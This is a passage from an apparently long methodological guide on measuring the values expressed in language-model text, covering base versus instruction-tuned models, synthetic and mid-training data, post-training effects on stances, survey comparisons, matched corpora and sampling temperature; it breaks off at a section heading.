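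Average sentence length matched well, at 24.9 words in the original Wikipedia articles and 23.2 in those by Llama 2 70B. Text length did not match. Llama 2's Wikipedia articles were nearly twice as long as the originals, at 821 words against 442, while Llama 3.3's forum texts had 311 words against 1,047 in the originals.

The researchers then compared five measures of complexity in each of the three genres. The measures included a standard readability score for whole texts and, for individual sentences, the depth of the grammatical tree and the number of different grammatical relations. In 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and genre, the Llama texts varied less than the human ones. For most measures where the human texts had many extreme cases, such as sentences with long clauses before the main verb, the Llama texts had fewer.

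Average complexity mostly rose in the Wikipedia and news texts, and tended to stay the same or fall in the forum texts. The models seem to have distinguished the genres and exaggerated each one. If they had reverted to the average of their training data, all three genres would have moved towards a common middle.

Llama 2 also added things that the source lacked. Its version of the Wikipedia article on the letter A ended with "In conclusion, the letter a is an important and versatile letter", although Wikipedia's guidelines forbid such compliments. Its news articles contained more quotations attributed to famous people, such as Warren Buffett and David Cameron, and tended to end like advertisements. A reader who had only the regenerated texts would wrongly conclude that encyclopedias praise their subjects and that news articles quote famous people more often than they do.

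The experiment does not show that a base model would make the same mistakes. At least four of the five models were instruction-tuned, and Ju and colleagues don't specify which version of the fifth they used. Post-training reduces diversity, as the measurements on Olmo 3 in the previous section showed, and it is an obvious possible cause of the tidy conclusions too. Running the same test on a base model and its instruction-tuned version would separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

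The loss of extreme cases is the most worrying result for a study of values. If stances follow the same pattern as sentence structures, a model could reproduce the average view in a genre but lose the unusual ones, and a researcher would wrongly infer that few people had expressed them.

### What recent base models are trained on

Even a base model that reproduced its training text perfectly would not reproduce the ordinary web, because developers now filter web pages with programs that score their quality. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions one, FineWeb-Edu, that gives high scores to academic topics and polished writing. If people express a view mainly in angry forum posts, a filter like this will make it rarer in the training text than on the web, even though nobody set out to remove it.

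Mid-training, the late stage of training before a base model's release, makes the training data less like web text, because it often adds questions with answers or instructions with responses. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the mid-training data of five models whose developers disclosed it in detail. Four of the models used instruction or question-and-answer data. One of these, the small Chinese model MiniCPM, trained on UltraChat, a collection of machine-written conversations with an assistant. The fifth, SmolLM2, had no such category, although synthetic textbooks made up 4 percent of its final mixture.

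Estimates of the size of this stage vary. Ceron and colleagues write that mid-training took 10 percent of Olmo 3's training compute. Judging by the names of the two data mixtures, the model was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 100 billion, which would put the share below 2 percent. Even a small share can matter. Tu and colleagues cite work in which instruction data made up about 1 percent of the training samples and still greatly reduced the amount of instruction tuning the model later needed. Mid-training is also the last stage of the base model's training, so no later data dilutes its effect.

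Mid-training may change expressed values less than it changes format. In Olmo 3's data, the left-right ratio hardly changed between pretraining and mid-training, and the political topics were very similar. A researcher who samples the finished base model might therefore see a much higher proportion of exam questions and worked answers than on the web, but a similar political balance.

Developers also have language models rewrite web pages before training on them. Tu and colleagues explain that this turns noisy pages into denser text, often as questions and answers, instructions or dialogue. The facts and some of the opinions still come from the original page, but the phrasing comes from a model that has usually been post-trained itself. An assistant's traits can therefore enter a base model that was never trained as an assistant. Pages that people wrote with chatbots and posted online have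 the same effect and are harder to identify.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, describes an extreme case. The researchers used about 58,000 Wikipedia articles to generate almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text, mostly questions with reasoning and answers. Models trained on this text follow instructions after a single stage of next-token training, with no supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so there is no separate base model to sample. The team also decided that 20 percent of the questions in the main part of the corpus should lead to a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. If one of these models hedges often, that is evidence of the team's decision, not of how often people hedge.

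### The case for davinci-002

One option is to use a base model from before training text began to include the output of other language models. Milička and colleagues compare davinci-002, the older OpenAI base model in their study, to steel made before the first atomic tests, which physicists value because it is free of radioactive fallout. They call it the most important base model in their corpora because they cannot rule out that newer ones, such as Llama, were trained on other models' output.

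This argument relies on dates rather than a measurement of how much machine text either model was trained on. The detector in Anand and colleagues' study flagged few base-model continuations, which suggests that the problem is limited in practice. But those continuations were filtered, and they followed human-written openings, which make a model more likely to produce human-like prose. Text generated without such openings might contain more assistant-like writing.

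The older model also has drawbacks. It is weaker, so imperfect learning will account for more of the difference between its text and human text, and researchers want to keep that error small when inferring what the training text contains. Its training data predates recent events, so its text cannot represent how people write about them. OpenAI has published neither the training data nor the model's parameters, so researchers cannot check an inference against the corpus or repeat a study once the company withdraws the model.

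Pythia avoids some of these problems. Its training corpus is public and, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out, dates from before assistant transcripts were available in meaningful quantities. But Pythia has no matching instruction-tuned version to compare it with, and it gave many invalid answers to the political questionnaire.

The choice of base model depends on what text it has to represent. For human text written before chatbots, davinci-002 or Pythia is the safer source. To find out what a current assistant inherited from its training, a researcher needs that assistant's own base model, including the effects of the synthetic data it was trained on, because those effects carry over to the assistant.

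### Checking a base model before using it

A researcher should start with the data documentation, which may give the date of the newest web pages, the filters, the share of synthetic text and the contents of any mid-training stage. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), which is unrelated to OpenAI's davinci, reports that its general web text comes from the non-synthetic part of a corpus called Nemotron-CC, but that its code data include a synthetic dataset. A researcher interested in prose could accept this model more readily than one trained on all of Nemotron-CC.

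Some developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Who Put the I in AI?* uses 32 checkpoints from a small OLMo model, 24 from the main pretraining stage and eight from mid-training, the stage after it. With checkpoints like these, a researcher can compare text sampled before and after mid-training to see whether that stage changed the result.

Without documentation, a researcher can get some evidence by generating many free completions and counting phrases that assistants use but other writers rarely do. A single phrase is not enough. The same study counted "as an AI language model" in a set of instruction data and found it between about 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion tokens, depending on the assumed length of a token. A model that wrote only such text would produce the phrase fewer than three times per million tokens on average, and 5 to 10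 percent of million-token samples would not contain it. If only 2 percent of the model's output resembled instruction data, the researcher would have to generate about 20 million tokens to expect one occurrence.

It is better to count a group of features together, such as labels for a user and an assistant, offers of further help, and multiple-choice questions with marked answers. The same count on human web pages from before 2022 shows how often these features occur anyway. This comparison is necessary because automatic counts include false matches. Milička and colleagues recorded refusals in 0.7 percent of davinci-002's Czech texts, although that model was not trained to refuse, presumably because some failed continuations looked like refusals.

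When the training data is open, a researcher can also measure the error in the inference directly. She draws random documents from the training corpus, gives the base model their openings, and codes the model's continuations and the original endings in the same way. If 12 percent of the endings and 9 percent of the continuations endorse tradition, the continuations understate that view by a quarter for those documents. A figure like this gives a rough idea of how large the error might be for a model whose data is secret, but she cannot use it to correct results from that model, which was trained on different text and may err in the opposite direction.

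## Using instruction-tuned text to infer what a deployed assistant expresses

How often an assistant endorses tradition depends on what people ask it. In the invented example above, 8 percent of an assistant's answers to ordinary requests endorsed tradition. Suppose that half of those requests were for practical help, such as fixing a spreadsheet, 30 percent were for help with writing, and 20 percent were for personal advice. Suppose also that 0, 10 and 25 percent of the answers to them endorsed tradition. The overall share is then

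$$A = \sum_k w_k\,a_k = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.08$$

where $w_k$ is the share of requests of kind $k$ and $a_k$ is the share of answers to them that endorse tradition. A researcher who asked only for personal advice would report 25 percent. If advice grew to 40 percent of requests and practical help shrank to 30, the overall share would rise to 13 percent without any change to the model.

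To support a claim about a deployed assistant, a researcher has to reproduce the requests that users send, in the same proportions. The model version, the system prompt, and any tools and filters that affect the answers also have to match the product's. This is difficult from outside the company. A researcher who uses a model through its programming interface (API) can write any system prompt but may not know what the product's prompt contains.

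### Essays to order and real conversations

The simplest way to get text from an assistant is to request it, for example by asking for 500 words on whether families should keep up religious holidays. These essays are easy to compare with human essays on the same topics, and other researchers can repeat the study. But the researcher has chosen the topic, and the wording of the request may favour one side. Any model that follows instructions will mostly praise tradition if asked for an essay on "the importance of tradition". At best, the essays give a good estimate of $a_k$ for one kind of request, and they provide no information about $w_k$.

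Real conversations provide both, but usually only the company that runs the assistant can see them. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model in 91 percent of them. A language model classified the conversations by whether the answers relied mainly on facts or required interpretation, and the researchers kept the 308,210 that required interpretation. These were only 44 percent of the sample, so a set of essay questions about values would be very unlike the assistant's usual work.

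Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in each remaining conversation. The researchers define a value as a normative consideration that appears to influence an answer, so the labels could include values the assistant only implied. If a user complained that their role at work didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". To protect users' privacy, the model labelled only the values they stated explicitly.

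The labelling produced 3,307 different values for the assistant and 2,483 for users. The assistant's most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4 percent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). The users' most common value, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8 percent. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to the assistant's consistent role and the users' varied priorities. The labelling rules probably explain some of it too, because they count implied values only for the assistant, which raises its percentages. The assistant averaged 4.0 labels per conversation and the users 1.48.

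Most of the assistant's values were rare, and many were specific to certain tasks. To find these associations, the researchers calculated an adjusted residual for each pair of value and task:

$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1 - p_v)(1 - p_t)}}$$

Here $O$ is how often the value and the task occurred together, $E$ is how often they would have if unrelated, and $p_v$ and $p_t$ are the overall shares of the value and the task. "Healthy boundaries" stood out in relationship advice and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. "Historical accuracy" had a residual of 24.55 for the analysis of controversial historical events, above the significance threshold of 4.33.

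A value can have a large residual for a task and still be uncommon in conversations about that task. Suppose a value and a task each occur in 1 percent of 300,000 conversations, so that they would occur together 30 times by chance. If they occur together 165 times, the residual is about 25, but the value appears in only 5.5 percent of the conversations about that task.

The frequencies also varied widely between tasks. Even transparency, which varied least relative to its average, had a standard deviation across tasks of 1.23 times that average. Tasks with few conversations presumably added some noise, but a researcher who sampled a different mix of tasks could still have obtained quite different percentages from the same assistant.

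In a separate step, the model classified how the assistant responded to the user's values. The assistant supported them in 42.7 percent of the conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6 percent, reframed them in 6.6 percent and resisted them in 5.4 percent. The remaining 35.7 percent contained no user values to respond to. By the other count, users stated no values in 54.9 percent of the conversations, so the classification of responses presumably also included values that users had only implied.

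The assistant resisted in about 8 percent of the conversations that included user values. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users seemed to want harmful or explicit content, and the typical user values in those cases were "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism". Few researchers would include such requests in a set of essay topics, so most studies based on essays would miss the situations in which, according to Huang and colleagues, an assistant states its ethical values most explicitly.

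Some of the values in an assistant's text also come from the user. The user and the assistant expressed the same value in 20.1 percent of conversations where the assistant supported the user's values, and in 1.2 percent of those where it strongly resisted them. The results could therefore change if different people started using the product.

The study covers one company's assistant during one week and leaves out rare interactions. The researchers acknowledge that a Claude model may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's answers. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8 percent of the time, but this mainly checks the values the model listed, not those it missed. The study also has no human baseline, since the users were asking for help and nobody else answered their requests. It therefore gives a good idea of what Claude expressed in use but doesn't show how a person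 in the same role would have differed.

Outside researchers can get closer to ordinary use with public collections such as WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and language models. They can sample the users' opening requests, send them to a current assistant and pay people to answer the same requests. The users' later messages are less suitable because they respond to what an older model wrote. The mix of topics may also differ from the product's, and researchers would then need the product's topic proportions to reweight the results.

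### What the ChatGPT system prompt changed

AI Brown, the English corpus that Milička and colleagues built from model continuations, includes a test of a real product's system prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo continued the same 500 human texts twice at temperature 1, once with the researchers' short prompt and once with the long prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023. The researchers took the long prompt from a leak that others had independently corroborated.

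The English refusal rates were 7 percent with the long prompt and zero with the short one. In the matching Czech corpus, they were 7.1 and 0.9 percent. Many refusals were under 100 words and gave some creative reason for not continuing.

The cleaned version of the corpus leaves out refusals, which makes sense for a study of style but could bias a study of values. The model probably refused some kinds of passage more often than others, and a refusal can itself express a value such as harm prevention. For a study of values, it would be better to keep refusals in the total and report them as a separate category.

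The long prompt also coincided with a large and fairly uniform change in style across genres. When Milička and colleagues grouped the generators by style, GPT-3.5-turbo with the long prompt was closer to GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5-turbo with the short prompt. A researcher who had only the short prompt and wanted to imitate the ChatGPT of late 2023 would therefore have come closer with one of the GPT-4 models than with GPT-3.5-turbo. At reproducing human style, GPT-3.5-turbo with the long prompt ranked near the bottom of all the generators in English but in the top quarter in Czech.

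The difference may not be due entirely to the ChatGPT prompt. The short prompt specified at least five thousand words in the same manner and style, whereas the ChatGPT prompt came with only a brief instruction to continue. Running the model with the brief instruction alone could separate the effect of the ChatGPT prompt from the effect of the instruction.

A study also has to use the same version of the model as the deployed product, and record that version so that readers can later tell which product the results describe. In AI Brown, "GPT-3.5-turbo" means a version that OpenAI released in June 2023. "GPT-4o" is a less precise name, because OpenAI revised that model frequently while it was ChatGPT's default. Companies also withdraw models, and Milička and colleagues believe that the original GPT-3 is probably lost forever. They therefore recorded the model identifier and generation date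 for each part of their corpus and archived the complete API responses.

### How post-training data changes the result

The same base model can become quite different assistants. Bhatia and colleagues demonstrated this with four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They tested the models repeatedly during post-training on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They drew the questions from prompts that people from 75 countries had written for an earlier project, and filtered out purely factual ones.

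Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent of them.

The researchers fine-tuned each base model separately on WildChat and on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of tasks and answers. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, WildChat raised the neutral share on immigration by 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. The share came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training steps. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but raised the supportive share by 0.15.

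These changes fit the content of the datasets. About 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, whereas 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues point out that WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to be neutral or to refuse. A researcher who tested the WildChat version of Llama would therefore partly be measuring how an OpenAI assistant tends to respond.

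Preference optimisation with two widely used datasets had less effect. The researchers explain that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in style and very little in stance. This fits the reweighting formula from the first section, in which stances with equal rewards keep their original ratio.

The researchers compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning with a reward model, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. The table shows how much each method changed the neutral share when used with the same preference data.

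| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which seems to understate them. The neutral share fell in all nine cases, and a fall of 0.24 is more than half the size of the rise that WildChat caused on immigration. On climate change, the choice of method affected even the direction of the change, as SimPO moved the model towards support by 0.27 and DPO moved it towards opposition by 0.10.

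The differences between methods were larger when the preference data favoured one side. The researchers generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, the reported shift towards support on immigration was 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, and there was no shift with PPO. A developer's preference data is therefore not enough to predict the assistant's stances.

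### When post-training exaggerates its data

An assistant may also express a majority view more often than its post-training data does. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with American survey questions on which two groups, divided by party, education or religion, gave different majority answers. The party comparison had 200 questions. The researchers split the questions into two sets and trained on 25 reworded versions of each question in one set.

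They then made eleven training corpora for each pair of groups, raising the share of answers that matched one group's majority from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They trained three base models in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT then both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

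The main measure is an agreement score,

$$\mathrm{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model chose the majority answer of each group. If 70 percent of the training answers were those of Democrats and the score for Democrats was 0.85, training would have amplified the imbalance by 15 points.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data had covered with different wording. SFT alone and the paths ending with DPO amplified it more than the paths ending with GRPO. On questions that the training data had not covered, the models still leaned towards the majority in the data, but on average less strongly than the data did. The results therefore suggest that assistants exaggerate the opinions in their training data on topics the data covers directly, but they don't support a general rule.

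Part of the amplification could come from the measure, which counts only the model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a 70 percent probability on every question would choose it every time and score 1. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities and still found amplification. However, when the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data, so researchers should test an assistant in the mode its users choose.

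Two assistants with the same opinions can also respond differently to pressure. In one test, the researchers told Llama models that some source supported the other group's answer. Among models that ended up neutral between the parties after two training stages, those already neutral after the first stage switched 21 percent of the answers in question. Those that had first leaned Republican switched 4 percent, and those that had first leaned Democratic switched 1 percent. Users argue with assistants and cite sources, so a study that asks each question only once can miss a difference that matters in use.

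Training one model on another's answers can also pass on opinions. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on answers that models with known leanings gave to questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. The smaller models picked up some of the leanings, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. If developers train on answers from other companies' assistants, as the spread of synthetic data suggests, some similarities between assistants may have a common source.

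### Comparing models with survey respondents

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models have values like people's by comparing 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics and other subjects. The researchers gave each model 242 survey items in 625 contexts, which combined five levels each of four kinds of pressure: economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy.

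They converted the answers into scores for ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, security and self-direction. For one value $d$, the score is

$$v_d = \sum_q w_{qd} \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,\phi_d(a)$$

where $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $a$ on item $q$, and $\phi_d(a)$ turns that answer into a number. The weight $w_{qd}$ is +1 if the item counts towards the value, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it is irrelevant.

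Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow set of values that does not reflect human diversity, partly because 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the population of any country. But they measured human variation between people and model variation between contexts, after averaging a model's answer probabilities in each context into a score.

Measuring the variance of a model's expected scores, rather than of its individual answers, can hide diversity. Suppose half of a population scores 0 on tradition and the other half scores 1, so the variance is 0.25. A model that reproduced this population perfectly would give each answer a probability of 50 percent, so its expected score would be 0.5. If it did so in every context, the variance of its expected scores would be zero, and the measure would classify a perfect copy of a divided population as having no diversity. A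 fairer test would draw individual answers from the model and keep them separate, although it would also need to link answers to different items as one person's answers are linked.

Comparing averages avoids this problem, and Zhang and colleagues report that differences in averages account for about 92 percent of the squared distance between models and human groups. But averages have another weakness when the comparison includes base models. Liu and colleagues found that, before any post-training, the base models in their experiment chose the first option on at least 94.9 percent of the questions, so they refused to interpret those answers as values.

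A habit of choosing the first option can look like a value. Suppose the first option favours tradition in 14 of 20 items about tradition and opposes it in the other 6. A model that always chose the first option would have a net score of 8 out of 20 in favour of tradition, regardless of the items' content. Shuffling the options would reveal the habit.

Zhang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of several models and found that instruction tuning concentrated the value profiles and shifted their centres. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, was also among the base models that favoured the first option in the other experiment. If it did the same here, some of the apparent change in values would come from the model learning to answer multiple-choice questions.

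The direction of the change is also uncertain. According to Zhang and colleagues, instruction tuning moved Qwen models almost directly towards the human average, while early Llama models moved in a rather different direction. They measured these directions on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, which places similar profiles near each other but does not reliably preserve distances or angles. The contrast would be more convincing if it also appeared in the original ten dimensions.

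### From one assistant to others

Comparisons between instruction-tuned models are somewhat safer, since all of them have learned to answer questions. These models differ widely in the same survey data. The table gives each model's spread across contexts and its distance from the average human profile. The human baseline for that distance is 0.527.

| Model | Distance from human average | Spread across contexts |
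|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | 0.128 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | 0.480 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | 0.221 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | 0.181 |

A researcher who tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro might conclude that instruction-tuned models have values unlike those of people, while one who tested only Hunyuan 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Tencent, might conclude the opposite. The two Claude models are close together in the table, but they most resembled different types of survey respondent. Zhang and colleagues also found that successive versions within a model family had different profiles, and they call the model version essential information in any study of values.

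Collecting more text from one assistant makes the estimate for that assistant more precise, but does not make it more representative of instruction-tuned models in general. With 10,000 independent answers, a researcher could estimate a share of 8 percent to within about half a percentage point, but would still have sampled only one assistant.

Suppose instead that she tests five assistants and finds that 4, 8, 9, 15 and 24 percent of their answers endorse tradition. The average is 12 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the average of all such assistants is about 2 to 22 percent. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the five as a random sample of independent models. If some of them were trained on the same synthetic data, they provide less information than five unrelated assistants would.

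## Building matched human and model corpora

Every model in a comparison has to start from the same human texts, because otherwise differences between the texts could be mistaken for differences between the models. Milička and colleagues built AI Brown and AI Koditex on this principle. They took 500 English texts from BE21 and 676 Czech texts from Koditex, a similar corpus, had the models continue the first 500 words of each, and kept the rest as the human reference. Only the instruction-tuned models also received a short instruction to continue in the same style. The English corpus covers 32 combinations of model, prompt and temperature and contains about 27 million tokens, while the Czech corpus covers 28 combinations and contains about 21.5 million tokens.

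### Choosing and splitting the human texts

BE21 belongs to the Brown family, a series of corpora that sample many genres, from news reports to romance novels, according to a common design. This variety lets researchers check whether a model handles some genres worse than others. But the corpus designers chose the proportions of each genre, so an average over all 500 texts describes their mixture rather than any particular kind of writing. A researcher interested in opinion columns would do better to collect several hundred columns than to rely on the few in a general corpus.

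Koditex needed more filtering. The researchers kept only written texts, left out poetry, and took one excerpt from each source so that no work counted more than once. They also left out translations, because the translators might have used machine translation.

The human texts should date from before machine-written text was common. Anand and colleagues checked this for each of their five genres. Their news articles appeared between 2007 and 2015, and their opinion pieces between 2015 and 2021. They found publication dates for 95 of their 100 student essays, and 92 of those had appeared before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The links to the other five no longer worked. A few doubtful essays would hardly change a result, but they are easy to replace.

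The models may have seen older texts in training. Milička and colleagues accept this risk for BE21 and report that no continuation reproduced an original text exactly. This is a weak test, since a model could copy two sentences of a novel and then diverge, or follow the plot without copying a word. A better check would be to measure the longest run of words that each continuation shares with the held-back text, and to repeat the analysis without the suspicious cases. Names and facts are also worth checking. GPT-4.5's continuation of the memoir about hope mentions a husband called Derek who caught the virus. If the real author has such a husband and the opening does not mention him, the model probably learned about him in training.

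A model cannot have seen texts from after its training cut-off. The training data for davinci-002 ends in June 2021, so a researcher could use texts from the 17 months or so between then and the launch of ChatGPT. Llama 3.1 has a cut-off of December 2023, which is after that launch, so the researcher has to choose between texts the model may have seen and texts a machine may have helped to write. The older texts are usually the better choice, because a researcher can at least test whether the model has copied them.

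The length of the opening matters too. Five hundred English words take up about 670 of the 2,049 tokens that davinci-002 can process at once, leaving almost 1,400 for the continuation. A long opening gives the model a lot of information about the style, but it often reveals the author's opinion as well. After 500 words in praise of family lunches on Sundays, almost any model will go on praising them, and differences between models will shrink. Anand and colleagues used only 75 to 100 tokens, which constrains a model less but makes it more likely to continue with the wrong kind of text. In a study of values, the researcher should also code the openings and report separately on those that already take a side.

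With a fixed budget, it is usually better to add openings than to generate several continuations of each one. Continuations of the same opening tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between their codes is $\rho$, then $n$ passages with $m$ per opening are equivalent to only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent passages. With 50 openings, ten continuations of each and a correlation of 0.3, 500 passages are equivalent to about 135. AI Brown has one continuation of each opening per setting, which avoids this loss. Repeated continuations are necessary only if the researcher wants to know how much a model varies after the same opening.

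### Choosing the models

A matched pair, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B in AI Brown, is better than two unrelated models, which also differ in size, age and training text.

The corpus also includes text from GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode and in chat mode, but comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of post-training because both models are instruction-tuned. In completion mode, the model continues the text a user sends, without a system prompt or separate turns. A developer can offer this mode for any model, however it was trained. AI Brown uses gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for completion mode, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. When OpenAI replaced its older completion models, it named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the successor to instruction-following models such as text-davinci-003, and davinci-002 as the successor to the base model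 davinci.

Davinci-002 is no longer a practical choice for generating new text. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is withdrawing, gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A researcher who wants text from a base model that predates the spread of chatbots now has to use saved text, such as the davinci-002 part of AI Brown, or generate it with an open model such as Pythia.

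Matched pairs for generating new text come mainly from developers that let anyone download their models. The table lists pairs from two recent studies. The names are easy to confuse because some developers add a label to the instruction-tuned model's name and others to the base model's.

| Family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta-Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
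| Gemma 2 | gemma-2-9b | gemma-2-9b-it |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo-3-1025-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |

A researcher used to Qwen2.5's naming who downloaded "Qwen3-14B" as a base model would get the instruction-tuned model instead. Version numbers can also differ within a pair. Grief-Albert and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 3 with an instruction-tuned model called Olmo 3.1, so researchers need to check the documentation for which base model the developer started from. Olmo 3 is the most useful of these families for separating the stages of post-training, since its developers also released the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO.

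Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released the more recent Qwen3.5 family in February 2026 and published base versions of several sizes, including one with 35 billion parameters. Qwen describes this version as "pre-trained only" but adds that it trained the tokens that mark turns in a conversation, to make later fine-tuning more efficient. These tokens normally appear in chats, and Qwen does not specify in the description what text it used to train them. A user of a smaller version has asked the team whether that model had any assistant-style training before release. Until the team documents this, researchers can use these models to study what current assistants inherit from their base models, but should be wary of treating their text as a sample of human writing.

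No base model is available for the strongest commercial assistants, so researchers can report only the total difference between an assistant's text and human text. They can add a matched base and instruction-tuned pair from an open model family to show how much that base model differs from human text and how much post-training changes its output. This would make an explanation of the commercial assistant's difference more or less plausible, but it would not measure either effect in that assistant. Researchers should not describe text from an instruction-tuned model as base-model text, even if they used the model in completion mode or removed its chat template.

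### Prompts for the two kinds of model

The short system prompt in AI Brown asked for at least five thousand words and told the model that the text need not be factually correct. No model could have written that much, because the researchers limited output to 1,400 tokens for older models and 4,096 for newer ones, and 4,096 tokens are about 3,500 English words. The request presumably helped keep models from stopping after a few paragraphs. It also means that some texts break off at the limit, so researchers can't draw conclusions from a missing ending.

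For Czech, the researchers had to write the instruction in English because some models refused instructions in Czech. Even then, several models sometimes answered in English or in a mixture of Czech and English.

Anand and colleagues tried to give each kind of model a prompt that suited it. The base model received a short label, such as "The following is an academic essay", followed by the opening. The instruction-tuned model was asked to write an essay on a given topic, beginning with the first 50 tokens of the same opening. The researchers then removed the opening from both outputs. Using separate prompts keeps the comparison from being distorted by a base model's poor handling of instructions or an assistant's poor handling of bare text.

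The drawback is that the two models receive different information. For news articles, the instruction-tuned model's request contained the journalist's summary, whereas the base model received only about the first 75 tokens. If the summary mentioned a bishop's objection to a new law, the assistant would probably include the objection and the base model probably would not. A coder might then record a difference in values that came from the summary. The AI Brown design is better for studying values because both models get the same 500 words and their prompts differ only in the added instruction. Anand and colleagues' prompts are better for studying ordinary writing requests because they are closer to what users ask an assistant to do.

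### Setting the temperature

AI Brown contains most models at temperatures 0 and 1, and GPT-3.5-turbo at 0.5 as well. Suppose that a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature $T$, each probability $p_i$ becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the three values become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing them by their total of 0.46 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The least likely word now appears about a fifth as often as before.

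This calculation applies to one token at a time, so lowering the temperature can make the most likely text less likely. Suppose a model continues a column with "But" 60 percent of the time and with "So" 40 percent. After "But" it has ten equally likely ways to finish the text, and after "So" it has only one. The text that starts with "So" therefore has a probability of 40 percent, and each of the others 6 percent. At temperature 0.5, the model writes "But" 69 percent of the time, and the probability of the "So" text falls to 31 percent. If the formula applied to whole texts, that probability would rise to 82 percent. At temperature 0, the model always starts with "But", so it never produces the most likely text.

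A lower temperature can make a common view rarer if the author tends to introduce it with a less common word. Researchers also cannot calculate the shares at temperature 1 from the shares at 0.5. A study of how often a model expresses a value should use temperature 1 for its main corpus and can use other settings as a check.

Many programs also apply a setting called top-p, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. With top-p at 0.9, the model in the example would choose only between the two most likely words, with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Anand and colleagues used temperature 1 with top-p at 0.95. Top-p prevents some nonsense but also removes rare wordings, so "temperature 1" alone does not fully describe their setting.

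Raising the temperature does not turn an instruction-tuned model back into a base model. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled their post-trained models at 1.5 to make survey answers more varied, but the answers still shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with one another as the base models' answers did. This may be partly because post-trained models concentrate probability on very few tokens. If post-training changed the probabilities in the example to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, a temperature of 1.5 would bring them only to about 0.91, 0.04 and 0.04. A much higher temperature would flatten them further, but it would also make errors more likely at every token.

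### Recognising failed texts

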